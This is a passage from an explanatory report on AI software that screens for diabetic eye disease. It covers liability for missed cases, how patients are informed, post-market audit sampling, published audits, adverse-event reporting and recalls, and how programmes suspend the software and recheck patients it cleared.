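A negative result from a completely black photograph might be an obvious malfunction, but an ordinary false negative probably would not be. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient has shown that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

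Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. Blindness is a typical injury when software fails to detect proliferative disease. The maker can rebut the presumption, for instance with evidence that prompt treatment would not have saved her sight, but it then has to argue causation, which is usually the hardest point for the patient.

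The main uncertainty is whether a false negative is a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its labelling, which helps a maker that clearly disclosed the error rate. They must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, and screening software arguably has that purpose. Treating every false negative as a defect would make the maker liable for all missed disease, including cases that even a good grader would not have caught. A court is more likely to ask whether the software should have detected this patient's disease, given its published performance and the quality of the photographs. A competitor's higher sensitivity would not be enough to prove a defect.

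The directive also limits a maker's ability to shift responsibility. An operator's poor photograph or a grader's agreement with the software does not reduce the maker's liability to the patient, although the patient's own fault can. A contract with the clinic cannot cap what the patient recovers under these rules. If the software was defective, the patient could claim her full loss from the maker, even if the software only assisted a human grader. The maker could then seek a contribution from others where national law allows.

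National law still governs negligence claims against clinics, doctors and graders. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). In the UK, the Law Commission opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 on treating software and AI as products. Legal 500 expects the Law Commission's final report in late 2027, so for now a patient in Scotland's triage programme cannot rely on such a change.

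### What patients should be told

The AMA's policy calls for clinics to tell patients, in language they understand, when AI influences a medical decision, and to record its use. Patients should also be able to request further review by a licensed clinician. For autonomous grading and triage, this means telling patients that software read the photographs and that no clinician has looked at them. A patient who hears only that "the doctor has your result" may reasonably assume that a doctor examined the photographs.

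A useful explanation would also cover the limits of a negative result. If IDx-DR were as accurate as in its pivotal trial and 12% of patients had referable disease, about one in 50 people with a negative result would have disease that needed a referral. Most of them would have a less severe form. The one-in-50 figure is easier for patients to use than a sensitivity of 87%, which they could mistake for a 13% chance that their negative result is wrong.

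The most valuable information for the woman in this case would have been that new floaters or blurred vision needed an urgent examination despite her negative result. With that advice, she might have reached a specialist after a small first bleed and before her retina detached. If the clinic did not give it, she could bring a separate negligence claim, but she would have to show that she had such symptoms and would have acted on the advice. If a clinic did give the advice, ignoring it could count against the patient.

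Patients also need to know that the test checks only for diabetic eye disease, that an unreadable result is not a normal result, and when to return.

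## Checking a system after it has been put into use

Lawsuits are a slow way to discover that a system is missing disease, because patients can sue only after a missed case has harmed them. Where nobody reviews each result, oversight means auditing the system. Someone has to measure how often it clears people who have referable disease, and someone needs the authority to stop it. The measurement has to continue because the trial behind a product's authorisation tested one version of the software with certain cameras, operators and patients, all of which can change.

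### Why accuracy changes after launch

A new camera can alter the colour, sharpness or field of view of the photographs. *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening* (Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues, 2025) lists image-capture protocols, pre-processing and file formats as other factors that affect performance. A hospital that compresses its images more heavily to save storage could therefore make the software less accurate without changing it.

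Operators can also affect a system's accuracy. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested a Zeiss product developed on photographs of dilated eyes. Field workers with little training went from house to house in 20 regions of India and photographed 20,489 eyes with a handheld camera that does not require dilating drops. The system's sensitivity was 72.1% and its specificity was 85.7%. Conditions changed abruptly in this test, but they can change gradually in the same way at an ordinary clinic if busy staff skip the drops or keep retaking a poor photograph until it just passes the quality check.

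A change in the patients being screened can be mistaken for a change in the software's performance. If fewer patients in later screening rounds have undiagnosed disease, a smaller share of the negative results will be wrong, even though the software is no better at finding disease.

Software updates are common. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received a new software version. An update can accidentally make a system worse, and the usual test for this is to run old photographs through the new version. Innolitics' *EyeArt v2.2.0* reports that this update was tested on existing images from 655 participants in an earlier pivotal study. Such a test compares two versions well because both grade the same eyes, but it cannot reveal a problem introduced by a new camera.

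### Why missed disease stays hidden

Nobody examines the patients the software has cleared, and the service's routine statistics barely change when the software starts missing more cases. Among 1,000 patients, 120 of whom have referable disease, software with 90% specificity would miss 12 cases if its sensitivity were 90% and 24 if it fell to 80%. The share of patients flagged would fall only from 19.6% to 18.4%, which is within the normal variation between one group of 1,000 patients and the next.

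Counting flags and unreadable results for each camera and clinic is still worthwhile, since the figures are already there and a sudden jump can reveal a dirty lens or a badly trained operator. But feedback from specialists is lopsided, because they see needless referrals and complain about them, while missed cases produce no complaints for months or years. A maker that responded only to complaints might raise the software's cut-off, causing it to miss more disease.

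### How many negative results to re-read

The direct way to find missed disease is to have people re-read a random sample of the negatives. Suppose 0.4% of negatives are missed cases of referable disease, which is close to EyeArt's rate in North East London. A programme that releases 50,000 negatives a year would miss 200 people. The table shows what re-reading samples of different sizes would find.

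| Negatives re-read | Missed cases found, on average | Found if the miss rate doubles | Upper 95% limit on the miss rate if none are found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 8 | 0.3% |
| 5,000 | 20 | 40 | 0.06% |

If a programme did 5,000 re-reads a year and investigated whenever they revealed 30 or more missed cases, it would detect a doubling in the rate of missed cases about 96% of the time, but a 50% increase only about half the time. It would raise a false alarm in about 2% of years.

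A clinic that re-reads 100 of its 1,000 negatives learns almost nothing about whether the system has started missing more disease. It would find no missed cases about two-thirds of the time at the normal miss rate, and nearly half the time if that rate had doubled. Re-reading all 1,000 would help the patients whose disease was missed, but it would still be a weak warning system. To keep false alarms at about 2%, the clinic would have to wait for nine missed cases before raising an alarm, and it would then fail to detect a doubling more than half the time.

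The last column of the table is based on the chance of finding no errors in *n* re-reads, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if a fraction *p* of negatives are wrong. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. A clinic that finds no errors in 100 re-reads can therefore say only that its miss rate is probably below 3%, which could still mean up to 30 people missed among its 1,000 negatives.

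Fifty clinics that each re-read 100 negatives can pool their results to get the same 5,000 re-reads as the national programme, and together they could notice a general decline. They would find it harder to spot one bad clinic this way. If a faulty camera raised one clinic's miss rate tenfold, the pooled total would rise only from 20 misses to about 24. The clinic's own count is a better indicator, because at the normal rate the chance of four or more misses in 100 is less than one in a thousand. But a sample of 100 from the faulty clinic would contain that many only a little more than half the time.

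The people who re-read the images make mistakes too. A grader with a specificity of 95% would wrongly mark about 250 of the 5,000 images as referable, which would make the 20 real cases hard to pick out. A second expert therefore has to settle each disagreement before anyone counts it as a miss. Macdonald and colleagues suggest examining all these disagreements for the kind of error as well as the number. This could show, for instance, that most misses come from one type of lesion.

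A programme can also use the sample to estimate sensitivity. If it has confirmed 5,000 referable cases among the patients the software flagged, and there are an estimated 200 more among those it graded negative, the software found 5,000 of 5,200, or 96%. Allowing for chance variation in the 20 sampled cases, the true figure is between about 94% and 98%.

Random sampling finds few of the most dangerous misses because they are so rare. EyeArt would have cleared only about 10 patients with proliferative disease in North East London in two years, and a 10% sample would contain about one of them. A programme could re-read more of the negatives from patients at higher risk, such as those with poor acuity, earlier retinopathy or barely readable photographs. In a hypothetical programme where a fifth of the negatives held 60% of the missed cases, re-reading 5,000 negatives from that fifth would find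 60 missed cases, compared with 20 from 5,000 chosen at random. The programme would still need some random re-reading elsewhere, because a new fault may affect patients nobody considered at risk.

Macdonald and colleagues note that a programme could raise the share for software from England's proposed 10%, temporarily or permanently, as English services already do for graders who are in training or below standard. Experts who advised NICE also recommended continuous performance audits, according to its *Expert comments*. An audit requirement with no sample size would be easy to satisfy and could leave a large fault undetected.

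### The audit of Google's system in India

*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* is the largest published audit of this kind, and its authors believe it is the first large-scale report on any authorised ophthalmology AI device in use. It covers Google's ARDA system, which had by then screened more than 600,000 people in the state of Tamil Nadu with Aravind Eye Hospitals.

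About once a quarter, the researchers randomly sampled roughly 400 images from all uses of the system. The study covers the sampled images from Aravind between January 2019 and July 2023. There were 4,537, each from a different patient, across 45 sites. Three American ophthalmologists graded each image, and the researchers kept only those on which the three reached a consensus. Because the sample included both positives and negatives, they could measure sensitivity and specificity directly.

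Among readable images, 146 showed severe or proliferative retinopathy. The software graded four of them as moderate, which gives a sensitivity of 97.0%, but moderate disease also led to referral, so all 146 patients qualified for referral. Specificity was 96.4%. The results were slightly worse when the researchers added macular oedema to the definition of sight-threatening disease. The software would not have referred 3.7% of those cases, or about 15 of 398, and the ophthalmologists had graded the missed cases as macular oedema.

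This is good evidence that the system worked well on average in ordinary use, but weaker evidence that it never misses advanced disease. It missed none of 146 cases, which by the rule of three is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 2%. The researchers estimate that the system has referred at least 22,200 patients with severe or proliferative disease since 2019. At a 2% miss rate, it would have failed to refer about 450 others.

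The consensus rule probably makes the software look more accurate than it is, since it removes images that experts could not agree on. The overall figures also combine four and a half years of screening. Each quarter had only about eight severe or proliferative cases, too few to show a small decline from one quarter to the next. An update that halved the software's sensitivity would have been noticeable, but not one that lowered it by five percentage points.

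Many of the patients also had other protection. At the hospitals, ophthalmologists examined everyone, and at the local vision centres an ophthalmologist reviewed each case remotely. Only the diabetes clinics relied on photography and the software alone. The authors include staff of Google and its sister company Verily, which have an interest in a good result. They still published the audit and urged other makers to do the same, though they describe the process as costly.

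### What later records can add

A national programme can check past negative results against patients' later outcomes. In Scotland, a central database stores the images and results of everyone in the programme and tracks each patient through screening, according to the World Health Organization's *Scotland, United Kingdom*. If a patient develops proliferative disease a year after a negative result, a grader can go back to the earlier photographs and check whether the software missed signs of disease. Experts then spend their time on the images the software is most likely to have misgraded.

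When graders review old photographs of patients who later developed disease, knowing the outcome makes a faint abnormality easier to see, so a fair review would mix in old photographs of people who stayed healthy. Some patients will have had normal eyes at the earlier visit and got worse quickly, so the software did not miss their disease. Others will have died, moved away or stopped attending, and the review may miss errors in their cases. The method is also slow, because the programme has to wait for the next visit, when the same software may clear the patient again.

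An archive of this kind also lets a programme test new software before using it on patients. *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme* (Fleming, Mellor and colleagues) used images and grades from 179,944 patients screened between 2006 and 2016. The new system flagged 22,600 of 22,948 screening episodes with referable disease (98.5%) and would have left 43.8% of all episodes for human graders. Only 744 images had the more reliable quality-assurance grades. Routine grades are a weaker standard for finding missed disease because they include any errors the old autograder made on images that nobody re-read.

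Scattered clinics have much less data. A family practice may never learn that a patient it cleared later saw an eye specialist in another health system. The maker may hold images from all its customers but not the patients' later diagnoses. The number of tests is also small. A database covering 107 million American patients, cited in the Indian study, recorded only 3,440 uses of the billing code for autonomous screening between 2019 and 2023. At a miss rate of 0.4%, all those tests would have produced at most about 14 missed cases. A shared registry that linked screening results to later eye examinations would help these clinics more than separate audits.

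### Adverse-event reports and recalls

Public records contain almost no reports of harm from these systems. At the end of May 2026, FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* page for retinal diagnostic software listed one adverse-event report and no recalls. The report, from 2025, is coded for glaucoma and raised eye pressure. Dilating drops or existing glaucoma, which the software does not check for, could explain it. The codes alone are not enough to determine the cause or whether the software contributed.

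The systems must have missed more disease than a single report suggests, because every pivotal trial recorded missed cases. A miss is reported only if another clinician finds the disease, learns that software cleared the patient earlier, retrieves the photographs and decides that the software was at fault. LumineticsCore's labelling makes the last step less likely. Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* warns that the product "will miss retinopathy in some cases", so a clinician may regard a false negative as expected performance rather than a malfunction.

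The FDA's adverse-event database, MAUDE, has the same weaknesses for other devices. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a study of heart catheters, describes substantial under-reporting and notes that the database does not record how often devices are used, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm from it. MAUDE may suit AI even less well, because a doctor can see and report a broken catheter, but a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 80% appears only when someone compares many patients. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* also questions how well the database captures problems specific to AI. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* reviewed 20 regulators' databases and concluded that such limitations are common.

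One retinal product has been recalled, but the recall is filed under a different device type, so a search of the retinal diagnostic class misses it. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall* (2022) concerns CARA, retinal analysis software from the Canadian company Diagnos. Version 4.7.2 was recalled because its AI-based features potentially lacked the necessary approval. Only version 1.2.1 had been cleared. Diagnos emailed its one affected customer in January 2022 to say that it should stop using the software immediately, and the recall ended in June 2024. The entry contains no finding about the software's accuracy.

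*From model failure to system harm* cites a study of 903 FDA-authorised AI devices of all kinds, of which companies had recalled 43 (4.8%). It also cites a study of 266 reports about machine-learning devices, 16% of which described actual harm. Neither figure is much help in estimating how often retinal software harms patients.

European rules place more weight on active monitoring. Under the Medical Device Regulation, makers must systematically collect and review data on how their products perform in use. *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Radiology, lists declining performance and missed lesions among the problems this monitoring should identify. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* uses the example of software that rules out prostate cancer on scans. It treats every missed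 or delayed diagnosis of significant cancer as an incident, and a cluster of them found on re-reading as a suspected serious incident. The hospital should preserve the evidence and alert the maker and the national authority. If retinal screening followed this approach, several missed proliferative cases in one audit sample would trigger a report even if no patient had yet lost their sight.

### Stopping a system and tracing patients

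A clinic or screening programme can stop using a system. The maker can withdraw a version or, if the software runs on its servers, switch it off for every customer. Companies start most recalls themselves, but the FDA can order one when a device is likely to cause serious harm, and national authorities in the EU can restrict a product or take it off the market. The programme will usually be quickest, provided it has decided in advance who can suspend the system and what result triggers a suspension. Without those decisions, an audit can find 40 missed cases where 20 were expected and lead only to a request for more data.

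A programme need not suspend the whole system. In the prostate example, one possible corrective action is to disable only the pathway that rules patients out. In retinal screening, the software would then keep sorting images, but a person would read every image it graded negative. A programme could also limit the suspension to one camera model or one software version.

Whoever stops the software also needs another way to read the images. In North East London, EyeArt would have cleared about 103,800 visits in two years, so suspending it would give graders about 1,000 more visits a week to read. A programme that had dismissed its primary graders could not keep up for long, and managers would be reluctant to suspend the software if they expected a backlog. A clinic with no graders would have to refer every patient for an eye examination or stop screening. Keeping some spare grading capacity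 costs part of the money that the software saves, but without it the power to suspend the software would be hard to use in practice.

Stopping the software does not help patients it has already cleared, who may not have another appointment for one or two years. Suppose the programme with 50,000 negatives a year discovers that the software's miss rate doubled six months ago. The software has since cleared about 25,000 people. About 200 of them have referable disease, and half of those cases were missed because of the fault. At an assumed five minutes per patient, re-reading all 25,000 image sets would take more than 2,000 hours.

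The programme can shorten the list of patients to recheck if its records link each result to the camera, the software version and the cut-off. It can also run the stored photographs through an earlier version or a competing product and have people read the flagged ones first. That would find the most obvious cases within days, but two systems can miss the same disease, so people should still read the photographs of the patients at highest risk. Patients with visible disease need an urgent appointment, and those with unreadable photographs need to be photographed again.

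A clinic that has not kept the photographs has no remedy except to invite every patient back. It should explain why and tell them to seek an examination immediately if they notice floaters or blurred vision. Some will have moved or changed doctors, and a practice without a central register may be unable to reach them. Before the first result goes out, the clinic should therefore plan to store the images and keep patients' contact details up to date.
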